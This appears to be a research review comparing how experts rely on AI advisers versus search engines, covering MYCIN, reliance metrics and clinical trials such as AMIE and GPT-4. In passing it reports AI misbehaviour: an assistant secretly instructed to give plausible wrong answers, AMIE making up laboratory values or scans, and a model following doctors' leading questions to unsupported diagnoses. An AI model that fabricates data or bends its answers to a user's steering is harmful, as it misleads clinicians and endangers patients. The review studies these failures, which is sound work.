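# Questioning AI advisers: how conversation, compared with search, changes experts' reliance on answers

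## What it means to question an AI adviser and to rely on it well

An AI adviser is a language model that a person consults in conversation for an answer or a recommendation. Doctors, lawyers and programmers now ask such models questions they would once have taken to a reference work or a colleague. Because the exchange is a conversation, they can ask for reasons or sources and object to the reply. Here, "expert" means a person trained in the field the question belongs to, not necessarily someone skilled at using AI. Researchers want to know whether being able to question the model helps experts accept right answers and reject wrong ones, or mostly makes them more willing to accept any answer it gives.

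### One question, put three ways

A hospital pharmacist has a patient who has been stable for years on warfarin, a blood thinner, and now needs an antibiotic for a urinary infection. The prescriber has ordered trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which can sharply strengthen warfarin's effect. The pharmacist must decide whether to let the order stand with extra blood tests or ask for a different drug.

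A search engine returns documents such as the drug's label, an interaction table and a review article, perhaps with a machine-written summary on top. None of the documents is about this patient. The pharmacist has to choose which to read and combine the information herself. She can rephrase the query or open another page, but she cannot ask the interaction table why it rates the two drugs as dangerous together, or whether the rating holds for a three-day course.

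When a pharmacist consults a human expert, such as a haematologist colleague, the haematologist will probably first ask about the patient's kidney function, allergies and last clotting test. The pharmacist can then question the recommendation, and the haematologist may give a reason, admit to guessing, or change the advice on hearing a new fact. The pharmacist also knows roughly how often this colleague is right.

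An AI adviser gives a clinician a written recommendation within seconds, based on the details she typed, and she can reply to it. A probe is any follow-up meant to test the answer. "Are you sure?" is a bare challenge because it expresses doubt without giving a reason. "The patient's kidney function is poor; does that change the choice?" is an informed challenge because it adds a fact. She can also make an outside check by looking the matter up or calling the haematologist. Probing is a limited test because the reply comes from the same source as the original answer.

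Pharmacists put such questions to language models. Pharmacy Times (2026) describes a study in which Ipema and colleagues took 30 drug-information questions that specialist pharmacists had already answered and entered them into five chatbots, including ChatGPT and OpenEvidence, a tool for health professionals. A test like this measures the quality of the answers, but researchers need separate measures of what pharmacists then do with good or bad answers.

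### The machine consultant that had to explain itself

People have wanted machines to explain their advice for about fifty years. MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections and antibiotics, chained together if-then rules collected from experts and prompted the physician for facts as it ran. Its explanations began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective chapter on the project, Edward Shortliffe had added a command that displayed the rule being considered in LISP, a programming language, and the team realised that showing the same rule in English would partly justify the program's question to a physician. In 1973 Gorry, who worked on a kidney-disease program at MIT, argued that a program for experts must give the reasons for its actions in terms a physician understands. Randall Davis then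 turned the debugging command into WHY and added a second command, HOW.

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, includes a session in which a physician uses the WHY and HOW commands. In response to a prompt about whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, the physician types WHY. The program prints that the answer will help determine the organism's category, lists three things already established about the organism, and gives the rule that if the infection did not begin in hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence" (0.8) for one family of bacteria. A second WHY moves up a level, to the reason the category matters, while HOW moves down, to the grounds for something already established. When the physician asks how the program established that the organism was Gram-negative, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question where the physician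 entered that fact.

Each of those replies came from a stored record, the history tree, which logged every goal, every rule tried and the reason a rule failed. MYCIN's explanations were therefore translations of the steps it had taken. But the program could not follow a dialogue, so the physician had to state each question in full without referring back to earlier ones. It also lacked the underlying medical knowledge that would explain why a rule was true. Today's AI advisers converse fluently, but a language model keeps no record like the history tree. When asked for its reasons, it generates more text, which may or may not match what produced the answer.

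In Teach and Shortliffe's *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, a survey first published in 1981, 146 physicians rated 15 possible requirements for a computer consultant from −2 to +2. They rated the ability to explain its decisions highest, at 1.42, and never making an incorrect diagnosis second from last, at −0.45. Teach and Shortliffe interpreted the results to mean that physicians would reject a system that "dogmatically offers advice", however accurate, and wanted something as close as possible to a human consultant. The sample was sympathetic, since 85 of the physicians had signed up for a course on medical computing and the rest had ties to Stanford. The survey also recorded only what physicians said they wanted and did not test whether they could catch a wrong answer.

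The early literature also gave two different reasons for wanting explanations. Gorry wanted the steps and facts laid out so that an expert could correct them. The MYCIN retrospective lists acceptance and persuasion among its aims, because physicians carry the responsibility and so must understand a recommendation and sometimes be persuaded of it. An explanation can serve both purposes when the program is right, but persuading the expert works against correction when the program is wrong. Researchers therefore need a way to distinguish the two in the data.

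### Reliance as a rate

The usual vocabulary starts from single cases. Over-reliance is accepting advice that is wrong. Under-reliance is rejecting advice that is right. Appropriate reliance is accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Counted over many cases these become rates:

- over-reliance rate = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers given
- under-reliance rate = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers given

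Measuring appropriate reliance requires both the share of right advice that people accept and the share of wrong advice that they reject. A single figure for overall reliance gives very little information. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that if an AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time, their accuracy can be anything from 33 to 100 per cent, depending on which third of its advice they overrule.

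All of these terms describe behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, point out that people can rely on advice without trusting the adviser. For example, a customer may distrust a bank adviser and still decide that following the advice is the best option available. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over one's own judgement or over contrary evidence, and it is one possible cause of over-reliance. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that people also rely on a system to save time or cut their workload. A tired pharmacist who accepts a wrong answer without reading it has over-relied, regardless of her attitude to machines.

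An invented example shows why the two rates matter. Two users each consult an AI adviser 100 times, and the adviser is right 80 times for each. A user who rejects right advice ends up with a wrong answer, but suppose a user who rejects wrong advice ends up with a right answer half the time.

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 80 | 76 (95%) | 70 (87.5%) |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 20 | 14 (70%) | 4 (20%) |
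| Right after rejecting wrong advice | 3 of 6 | 8 of 16 |
| Final answers right, of 100 | 79 | 78 |

A scores one point higher than B on accuracy, but A lets through 14 of the adviser's 20 mistakes and B lets through four. If harder cases made the adviser right only half the time and nothing else changed, A would score 55 and B about 64. For a pharmacist, whose job includes stopping the occasional dangerous order, B is the better colleague. This matters when reading the literature because accuracy is its most common measure. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, 16 of which reported decision accuracy.

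### Own answer, advice, final answer

Even the two rates don't measure how often the adviser changed a user's answer. User A accepted 76 right answers but may have known most of them already. If A would have given the same answer unaided in 60 of those cases, the adviser changed A's answer in only the other 16.

Experimenters measure reliance with the judge-advisor design, which *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* traces to Sniezek and Buckley in 1995. The participant (the judge) gives an answer, sees the advice, then gives a final answer. For numerical questions, experimenters usually calculate a weight for the advice from how far the participant moves toward it. If a pharmacist estimates a dose of 40 mg, reads advice of 60 mg and settles on 50 mg, she has moved halfway, so the advice has a weight of 0.5. For questions with a right and a wrong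 answer, experimenters look at cases where the first answer and the advice differ, and record whether the participant switches or keeps the first answer. When the two match, reliance cannot be inferred, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also stresses.

Schemmer and colleagues build two stricter rates on this. The first is how often users switched when they began wrong and the advice was right. In the example, A had 20 such cases and switched in 16, a rate of 80 per cent, compared with 95 on the cruder measure. The second is how often users kept their answer when they began right and the advice was wrong. The choice of definition can change whether the same behaviour counts as over-reliance. If a doctor starts with a wrong diagnosis, reads the same wrong diagnosis from the AI and keeps it, the older convention counts that as over-reliance, while Schemmer and colleagues exclude the case.

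In judge-advisor experiments, people write down an answer before they see advice. Hardly anyone does this in ordinary work, and a person who has just committed to an answer may be inclined to defend it. The experiments could therefore understate how readily people accept advice in practice.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) raise a deeper objection in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, arguing that it is a mistake to judge reliance by whether the advice turned out to be right. Suppose a user is right half the time, the adviser is right 80 per cent of the time, and the user has no way to tell good advice from bad. The user should accept all of it, but the case-by-case definition would give them an over-reliance rate of 100 per cent because they accept every piece of wrong advice. Guo and colleagues instead define the reliance level as the probability that a user chooses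 the AI's answer when it differs from their own. They judge whether that level is too high or too low by comparing it with that of a perfectly rational user who has the same information. They then divide the lost performance into the part due to following the AI too often or too seldom overall and the part due to following it in the wrong cases.

Their point is sound, and it means an over-reliance rate describes what users did without by itself showing that they were wrong to do it. In their framework, an explanation of the AI's recommendation adds nothing for a perfectly rational user, who could already extract everything useful from the case and the recommendation. That fits a classifier that highlights parts of a skin image, but a language model can give the pharmacist a fact she did not have, which she can then check. Questioning might therefore supply the information needed to tell good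 advice from bad, though that needs testing.

### Discrimination and acceptance tendency

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, gives a compact way to make the same split. Let H be the share of right advice a user accepts and F the share of wrong advice the user accepts. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

where z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) about −1. The first quantity, d′, is discrimination, or how much more often the user accepts right advice than wrong. At zero the user accepts both equally often. The second, c, captures acceptance tendency. A negative c belongs to a user who leans towards accepting advice whatever its quality, and a positive c to one who leans towards rejecting it.

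User A has d′ = 1.12 and c = −1.08, and User B has d′ = 1.99 and c = −0.15. Their accuracy differed by only one point, but they differ greatly in sensitivity (d′) and bias (c).

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied this analysis to ten existing datasets with over 41,000 judgements. Four of the ten came from medicine, with dermatologists judging skin lesions and endoscopists looking for lesions during colonoscopy; much of the rest came from lay people. The advice was a fixed answer that users could read but not reply to. When the AI disagreed with them, people adopted its answer 34 per cent of the time if it was right and 20 per cent of the time if it was wrong. Those pooled rates give a d′ of only about 0.4 and a c of about +0.6, which means that these users were poor at telling good advice from bad and leaned towards ignoring it. That leaning counts against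 the assumption that people simply accept what a machine tells them.

Explanations did not reliably help people tell right advice from wrong. Four of the datasets included versions with explained advice, and Berger and colleagues found no clear overall pattern of improvement. In the one set with dermatologists, explained advice did no better than advice alone. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding plain-language explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations' effect on people's willingness to follow advice did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice, and participants overruled wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7 per cent) as without (40.0 per cent). The gain seems to come from people accepting advice more often, which helps as long as most of the advice is right.

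*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports a similar result, though it measures something slightly different. The experiment asked 290 lay participants whether a given theme was present in word puzzles, so its d′ and c describe judgements about the puzzle rather than the advice. Overall accuracy did not differ between the groups, but participants who saw an AI recommendation needed less evidence before saying yes than those working alone. The shift was largest when an explanation accompanied the recommendation. Benk and Miller conclude that expertise gives no protection, because participants with more task knowledge shifted just as much. However, results from people who know more about word puzzles are weak evidence about professionals such as radiologists. This gap is typical of the field, since 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices.

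None of these experiments let people argue with the adviser, and conversation makes reliance harder to measure. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that a language model's output can be partly correct, so "accept" and "reject" no longer cover all the options. The advice can also change during the conversation. If the pharmacist objects and the model switches from a right answer to a wrong one, she may reject the first answer and accept the second, and a study has to record both decisions to make sense of what she did.

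With those cautions, the same terms can describe the effect of questioning. Imagine a third user who reads the same adviser's 100 answers without replying, accepts 64 of the 80 right ones and 8 of the 20 wrong ones, and scores 70. Now suppose this user questions every answer. If the replies are simply persuasive, the user might accept 73 right answers and 12 wrong ones. d′ then stays at about 1.1, c falls from −0.29 to −0.80, and the score rises to 77. If the replies instead expose weak answers, the user might accept 71 right answers and 5 wrong ones. d′ then rises to about 1.9, c barely moves, and the score rises to 78 or 79. Both outcomes would count as successes if judged only by accuracy.

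Questioning an AI adviser may improve an expert's ability to tell right advice from wrong, increase the expert's tendency to accept advice in general, or both. The second effect is plausible because experiments have found that a conversation persuades people more than a fixed hint does, and trials in which physicians receive deliberately wrong advice measure the harm it could cause. An expert can gain from questioning only if the tool's answers are worth questioning and a page of search results would not have served just as well.

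## Chatbots compared with search engines

The cleanest comparison of the two tools tested lay people. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, ran the experiment in spring 2023 with 90 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Participants imagined running an urban delivery service and, in each of five tasks, chose between two SUVs. The right choice was the one with more cargo space for its length. One group used a search engine built on Bing, which returned links with short descriptions. The other used a tool built on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of that time, which replied in sentences.

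People using the language model took about half as long as people using search (1.6 minutes per task compared with 3.4) and typed slightly fewer queries (1.9 compared with 2.5). They also included more detail in each query. Spatharioti and colleagues counted the vehicles, measurements and calculations in each query, up to a total of five, and the averages were 3.4 with the model and 1.8 with search. On the first four tasks, where the model's facts were usually right, 95 per cent of choices were correct with the model and 92 per cent with search, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

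The fifth task included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, for which GPT-3.5 tended to give the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. Accuracy was 93 per cent with search and 47 per cent with the model. Of the 51 people using the model, all 27 who received a wrong answer chose the wrong car and all 24 who received a right answer chose the right one, so their discrimination between right and wrong advice was zero. When people follow a tool this completely, their accuracy equals the tool's, so the model would have had to be right 93 per cent of the time on this task to match the search engine.

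The wording of queries made some difference to the accuracy of the model's answers. Most of those who received a wrong answer to a single query had pasted in the task's question, while people who rephrased it tended to get a right answer. The 11 participants who typed four or more queries all got accurate replies, but nobody who received a wrong answer queried the model again. Participants rated the model and the search engine as equally reliable but much preferred using the model.

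In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues tested a colour-coded warning. All 120 participants used GPT-3, an older model, because its output included the probability it had assigned to each piece of text. One group saw measurements in red when that probability was 50 per cent or lower, a second group also saw measurements with higher probabilities in green, and a control group saw plain text. On the last of three tasks, where the model's first reply was usually wrong, 26 per cent of the control group chose the right car, compared with 53 per cent of the red-only group and 58 per cent of the group that saw both colours.

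The colours worked by prompting people to ask again. Among participants in the two colour groups who began by asking for the whole comparison, 5 of 24 followed up in the second task, where the answer was right, and 15 of 31 did so in the third. In the control group only 2 of 19 followed up in either task. The extra checking was therefore mostly in the task where it was needed. However, the researchers had given the model the true measurements for every query except the first one in the last task, so a participant who asked again was very likely to get the right figure. Asking an ordinary chatbot again after it has made a mistake may not correct the error.

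Neither experiment allowed conversation. The researchers instructed the model to reject any query that referred to an earlier one, to keep the two groups in the first experiment as similar as possible. People can evidently over-rely on a language model even when they cannot hold a conversation with it.

### Learning from summaries

Marketing professors Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun let people keep prompting the language model. *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (Melumad, 2025) describes their seven experiments, which had more than 10,000 participants. In most of the experiments, people used either a language model or Google to learn about a topic, such as planting a vegetable garden, and then wrote advice to a friend. Those who had used the model felt they had learned less and put less effort into the advice. Their advice was also shorter and more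 generic, and it contained fewer facts. *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (infoDOCKET, 2025) reports that in one experiment, 1,501 evaluators who did not know which tool the writers had used found the model-based advice less helpful and less trustworthy.

AI summaries led to shallower knowledge than web search even when both presented the same facts, so the difference wasn't simply due to Google showing people more varied information. In Melumad and Yun's second experiment, which Hedrih (2026) describes in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, each of 1,979 participants typed one query and then saw the facts either as a series of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. The difference also remained when both groups used Google and one of them learned from its AI Overview, the machine-written summary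 above the results. Adding live links to a model's summary did not help, because people who had read the summary had little interest in opening them.

An earlier experiment had a similar result. Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024), in *Cognitive ease at a cost*, had 91 university students research nanoparticles in sunscreen with either ChatGPT-3.5 or Google. They found that using ChatGPT reduced the students' mental effort but also the depth of their research.

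These results bear only indirectly on reliance. Melumad and Yun measured how rich a piece of advice was, and their participants did not have to decide whether an answer was right. As Hedrih notes, the participants' pay did not depend on the quality of what they wrote. A pharmacist checking an order has more at stake. Shallower knowledge could still make her less likely to notice a wrong answer, but the experiments did not test this.

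### When lay users can see the source

In a more recent study, *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Bassignana and colleagues (2026) asked 917 people questions whose answers lay in YouTube videos of up to five minutes. One group had only the videos. The others could also ask a chat assistant, based on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, anything they wished. To measure the effect of wrong answers, the researchers secretly instructed the assistant to give some of these people plausible wrong answers in the third and last round. The control group had no search engine, so the study compares an AI adviser with the original source rather than with search.

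Many participants skipped the passage that contained the answer. Among those who did, the helpful assistant raised accuracy by 27 to 35 percentage points over the control group, and the deceptive one lowered it to about 20 per cent. People who had watched the relevant passage scored only 5 to 9 points below the control group when the assistant deceived them. Average confidence stayed near 4.5 out of 5 in every group. Participants chose whether to watch, and the more careful ones may have done so more often, but a gap this large suggests that seeing the evidence protected them. Being able to chat with the assistant did not protect those who skipped the passage, although a model instructed to deceive is a hard test of whether questioning helps.

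With ordinary models and ordinary questions, lay people seem to do about equally well with either tool. In *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models for Navigation*, Simmich (2025) gave 97 adults in Queensland eight tasks about the Australian health system, such as finding a nearby mental health centre. Those who used Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that searches the web, averaged 68.2 per cent, and those who used Google averaged 65.9. Copilot users did clearly better on two tasks, including naming the right service for aged-care applications, which 84 per cent of them did, compared with 58 per cent of Google users. But answers earned marks for correct details and lost none for wrong ones, so the scores would have missed some of the harm that a mistaken answer can do. Møller and colleagues summarise experiments by Taylor and Richey and by Luettgau and colleagues in which chatbots and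 Google also produced broadly similar gains in knowledge on political questions.

### Twenty internists and 302 hard cases

The fullest comparison among experts is a trial of AMIE, a language model that Google fine-tuned for medical reasoning. McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, all at Google or Google DeepMind, report it in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (2025). They took 302 diagnostic puzzles from the New England Journal of Medicine, each with a known final diagnosis. Twenty American specialists in internal medicine, with a median of nine years' experience, worked through the puzzles and wrote differential diagnoses, which are ranked lists of the conditions that could explain a patient's illness.

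Two doctors with similar experience read each case, and each first listed three to ten diagnoses unaided. One then revised their list using internet search and any other reference sources. The other revised theirs using AMIE and could also consult the same sources. The researchers chose at random which doctor used AMIE.

The main measure was top-10 accuracy, the share of lists that included the right diagnosis. The doctors' lists scored 44.4 per cent after search and 51.7 per cent after AMIE. AMIE alone scored 59.1 per cent, even though it received only the text of each case and the doctors also saw the images and tables.

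The changes to the lists are more informative than the final scores. In 73 cases, doctors with AMIE added a right diagnosis that they had missed, and in 11 they dropped one that they had already listed. Doctors with search added one in 37 cases and dropped one in 12. Given the final scores, these counts imply that the unaided lists included the right diagnosis in about 31 per cent of cases in the AMIE group and 36 per cent in the search group. The search group therefore started ahead, so the final scores understate the difference between the tools. When the right diagnosis was missing at first, doctors found it in about 35 per cent of cases with AMIE and 19 per cent with search.

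The losses were similar, 11 and 12, and give no sign that AMIE led doctors away from right answers more often than search did. But doctors seldom had to reject anything on this measure, because they could add a wrong suggestion and still keep the right diagnosis on the list. The typical list grew from six entries to eight with AMIE and seven with search. Only one diagnosis can be first on the list, and the tools hardly differed in how often it was the right one. The right diagnosis came first in 15.9 per cent of lists before assistance, 24.3 per cent after search and 25.2 per cent after AMIE.

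AMIE therefore led the doctors to consider a wider range of conditions but did not make them noticeably better at choosing between those conditions. The added conditions seem to have been sensible, because specialists who graded the lists without knowing their origin rated those written with AMIE as more appropriate than those written with search (4.06 out of 5, compared with 3.80).

### What the internists asked

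The doctors asked AMIE a mean of 2.92 questions per case and a median of two. The researchers had asked them to open with a suggested prompt requesting the ten most likely diagnoses and the reasons for them, so a typical doctor added about one question. The questions averaged nine words and the replies 238. The doctors could also search, but they used other tools in fewer than 5 per cent of AMIE tasks, so they rarely checked its answers against another source. Doctors in the search group used UpToDate, a clinical reference work, in 34 per cent of tasks, Google in 30 per cent and PubMed, a database of medical papers, in 22 per cent.

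The doctors also could not question the model as freely as in an ordinary chat. The researchers warned them not to ask about information missing from the case, because a pilot study had shown that the model could make up laboratory values or scans when asked about them. The prompt template published by McDuff and colleagues includes the case and the doctor's current question but has no place for earlier replies. With that template, a doctor could ask something new about the patient but could not effectively question AMIE about its last answer, because the model would not have received it.

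Several doctors said in interviews that their follow-up questions could steer AMIE towards another diagnosis and lead it to conclusions the evidence did not support, though they said they recognised when this happened. The doctors also tended to stay close to their own first lists of diagnoses. McDuff and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why assisted doctors scored lower than AMIE alone, and that writing a list before using AMIE may have strengthened the tendency.

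The interviews also suggest that a model has an advantage over search when the doctor has no clear hypothesis. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023), the preprint of the trial, quotes a clinician who found search adequate when they already had a good idea of the possible diagnoses. When they did not, a query such as "infectious causes of headache" returned little of use, whereas the model suggested further conditions worth considering. Doctors often lack a clear hypothesis in hard cases.

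Only 159 of the 302 cases came from internal medicine, the doctors' own field. Top-10 accuracy on those cases was 47.8 per cent with search and 52.8 per cent with AMIE. The gap was much larger in the 42 neurology cases, at 36.6 per cent with search and 51.2 per cent with AMIE, but search was slightly ahead in the 33 paediatric cases. These subgroups are too small to support firm conclusions. Still, the trial's average combines cases the doctors handled as experts with cases they handled as experienced doctors outside their field.

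### Physicians who gained little from GPT-4

An earlier trial found almost no benefit from access to a chatbot. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians, about half of them still in specialist training, an hour to work through up to six cases. All could use their normal resources, such as UpToDate and Google, and half could also use ChatGPT with GPT-4. The physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, findings for and against each one, and their choice of next steps. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

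The trial took place in late 2023, and 29 of the 50 physicians had never used such a model or used one less than once a month. They also had to decide what to type, while AMIE's window already contained the case and a suggested first question. Goh and colleagues had refined their own prompt repeatedly before running GPT-4 alone, so the physicians may never have seen answers as good as those that scored 92 per cent, or they may have seen good answers and passed over them. The scores alone don't show whether the physicians needed better prompts or better judgement of the replies.

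The trial also does not rule out a useful benefit. The estimated gain was two percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a loss of four points to a gain of eight.

### Residents reading brain scans

A study in Munich kept records of whether doctors had been shown the right diagnosis. In *Human-AI collaboration in large language model-assisted brain MRI differential diagnosis*, Kim, Wihl and colleagues (2025) gave six radiology residents 40 difficult brain scans, each with an arrow marking the abnormality. The residents were qualified doctors but had only about six months' experience with brain MRI. Each read half the scans with ordinary internet search and half with Perplexity (running on GPT-4), a chatbot that searches the web and cites its sources. They could name up to three diagnoses for each scan, and could also search the web to check Perplexity's suggestions.

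The residents included the right diagnosis among their three in 61.4 per cent of readings with the chatbot and 46.5 per cent with search. Reading time and confidence did not differ measurably. Kim and colleagues had chat logs for 113 of the 114 chatbot readings, and in 73 of them the model's replies included the right diagnosis. The residents named it in 60 of those 73. They also found it in 10 of the 40 readings where the replies did not include it, apparently through their own searches.

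The residents correctly diagnosed a quarter of the cases in which the chatbot failed, but missed about 18 per cent of those in which it succeeded. The chatbot's replies mentioned an average of 7.6 diagnoses per case, and the residents had to narrow these down because they could submit only three.

In 9.2 per cent of cases, the residents gave the chatbot inaccurate information, for example by describing a malformation within the brain as lying outside it. The chatbot received only their descriptions, not the scans, so asking it to defend its reasoning would not have exposed this kind of error. Its replies contained false statements in 11.5 per cent of cases, even though they cited web sources. Each reply cited 13 sources on average, which Kim and colleagues considered too many for a reader to verify individually.

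The residents typed an average of 2.12 queries per case. Nearly two-thirds of the queries were direct questions about possible diagnoses, and another 11 per cent were requests for sample images. The residents valued being able to ask follow-up questions without repeating the context, but they used most of their queries to get more information rather than to challenge an answer.

### Students, and two useful questions

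Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) report a much larger benefit in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, though among people who were not yet experts. They asked 68 German medical students to diagnose three written cases. Both groups could use ordinary resources, which for nearly everyone meant Google, and one group could then also use ChatGPT-4o. The students' first-choice diagnosis was right 77.5 per cent of the time with the model and 32.4 per cent without it. The assisted students slightly outperformed the model itself, whose first suggestion was right 71.6 per cent of the time.

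The opposite happened in one of the three cases, which described a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis. Of the 34 students in the ChatGPT group, 25 diagnosed her correctly before consulting the model. For about two-thirds of them, the model put juvenile idiopathic arthritis first, a disease that by definition begins in childhood. Afterwards, only 18 students were right, and the number who chose the juvenile disease had risen from one to 13.

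Two students who had started with the right diagnosis and received this wrong suggestion asked the model about the age limit for the juvenile disease. Both then kept their original answer. They knew enough to pick out the fact the suggestion depended on, and the model's reply let them test it. Two cases are only anecdotal evidence, but they show how a specific question can expose a mistake. Half of the ChatGPT group asked no follow-up questions.

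The model also seems to have weakened the link between confidence and accuracy. Before using it, students who felt more confident were more likely to be right. Afterwards, average confidence was 7.0 out of 10, up from 5.2. A student's confidence no longer predicted whether they were right, though the estimate of this link is imprecise.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compares students using ChatGPT-4.5 with students using Google with its AI features disabled. The ChatGPT students performed better but retained less and felt less ownership of their work. This fits what Melumad and Yun found with gardening advice, and it shows that people can perform better on a task while learning less from it. These participants were also students, and an experienced programmer who already knows the material has less learning to lose.

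### Why search is not a neutral baseline

Search, the baseline in the comparisons so far, also affects people's judgement. Yanagita, Ishizuka and colleagues (2025), in *Relationship between diagnostic accuracy and self-confidence among medical students*, gave 48 Japanese medical students ten short descriptions of patients with common diseases. The students made a diagnosis and rated their confidence from 1 to 7, then did both again after using Google. The share of correct diagnoses rose from 63.6 to 76.2 per cent, and typical confidence rose from 4.9 to 5.9.

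Confidence rose even when the students remained wrong:

| Before Google | After Google | Responses | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 286 | +0.87 |
| Right | Wrong | 13 | +0.46 |
| Wrong | Right | 72 | +2.00 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 99 | +1.20 |

The students became more confident in 75 of the 99 cases where their diagnosis was wrong both times, and less confident in only five. The study had no group that reconsidered the case without a tool, so some of this increase may have nothing to do with Google. Students who were right from the start may also have had less room to move up the scale. But the interviews suggest how search could contribute. One student described being convinced when search results matched their initial diagnosis. A person who chooses both the search terms and the pages to read can easily find support for a mistaken idea.

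This complicates the Munich finding that confidence was the same with the chatbot and with search. Both tools could have inflated confidence, or neither could have. Telling these apart would require a comparison group that used neither tool.

The quality of a search baseline also depends on what other people have already published. Spatharioti and colleagues found that their search users often reached ready-made pages comparing two vehicles, which helped them answer with a few simple queries. Someone searching for a rare illness may find no such page. *Which is a better programming assistant?* (2023) uses another kind of baseline, comparing 23 people using ChatGPT with 21 using Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. On Stack Overflow, other programmers have already done much of the work of turning documents into an answer.

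Search engines have changed since many of these experiments. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites an analysis by SparkToro, a market research company, which found that as many as 68 per cent of Google searches in the United States in early 2026 ended without a click through to a website. People who stop at the results page may be reading a machine-written summary there, much as Melumad and Yun's AI Overview group did. Researchers can switch the summaries off to get a cleaner comparison, but the result then describes a form of search that many people no longer use. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) notes that experiments usually confine people to a chatbot or a search engine, while real users can turn to both.

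### Better information or the chance to question it

Even with an ideal search baseline, these experiments could not show what questioning contributes, because a chatbot differs from a search engine in the information it supplies as well as in letting the user reply. Comparing the model's own answers with the users' results in the four medical comparisons shows this problem. The comparisons use different measures, so their figures are comparable only within a row.

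| Comparison | Participants | Measure | Search or usual resources | Model available | Model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDuff and colleagues | 20 internists | Right diagnosis in list of up to ten | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Goh and colleagues | 50 physicians | Median reasoning score | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Kim and colleagues | 6 radiology residents | Right diagnosis among three | 46.5% | 61.4% | 64.6%, anywhere in the replies |
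| Roemer and colleagues | 68 medical students | Right first diagnosis | 32.4% | 77.5% | 71.6% |

In the AMIE trial, a doctor who copied the model's list without asking anything further would have been more likely to include the right diagnosis than a doctor with a search engine. The same holds for the first diagnosis in the rheumatology trial. A group with a chatbot can therefore do better than a group with search even if its questions add nothing. Questioning could even do some harm, for example by steering the model towards an unsupported diagnosis, and the chatbot group could still do better because it had better information.

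Goh and colleagues found almost no benefit from access to GPT-4, but that does not show that questioning an adviser is useless. The physicians might have written poor prompts or disregarded good replies, and a trial that compares only final scores would give the same result in either case. The fact that the students beat ChatGPT-4o does not settle whether questioning an adviser helps, because they also had their own knowledge and could use Google.

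Separating the two effects requires a group that receives the same first answer but cannot reply to it. If internists who read AMIE's opening list as a fixed answer also reached 51.7 per cent, the advantage over search would come from the list, and the conversation would have added nothing on that measure. If they reached only 46 per cent, the conversation would account for most of the advantage. Some experiments use the same adviser and vary the interaction in this way, mostly with lay participants.

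Such a comparison would also need participants to ask follow-up questions. In the AMIE trial, participants asked a median of two questions per case, and the researchers had suggested the first. Half of the rheumatology students using ChatGPT asked nothing after the opening prompt.

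## Whether users question the answer, and where they check it

People often reply to AI advisers, but most replies ask for more or move on, and only a minority test what the adviser said. Most of the evidence is about the general public, and the few studies of experts are small.

### Six ways to test an answer

The pharmacist with the warfarin patient could probe an AI adviser's recommendation in several ways.

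| Probe | Example | What it could reveal in principle |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for reasons | "Why does this antibiotic strengthen warfarin's effect?" | A step or fact she knows to be wrong |
| Asking for sources | "Which guideline recommends that?" | A document she can open, or the lack of one |
| Pointing to an inconsistency | "You advised against this drug, but your plan includes it." | Which statement the adviser keeps, and what else depended on the other |
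| Offering a rival answer | "Wouldn't nitrofurantoin be safer?" | Considerations that the first answer left out |
| Bare doubt | "Are you sure?" | Whether the answer is stable |
| Asking again in a new conversation | The same question, typed afresh | Whether the answer depended on chance or on earlier messages |

If the answer changes when the pharmacist expresses doubt without giving a reason, she learns that it was unstable but not which version is right. She usually needs to know something about the subject to point out an inconsistency or suggest a different answer, so experts have an advantage there. Asking again in a new conversation removes the influence of the earlier exchange, but the model can repeat its mistake.

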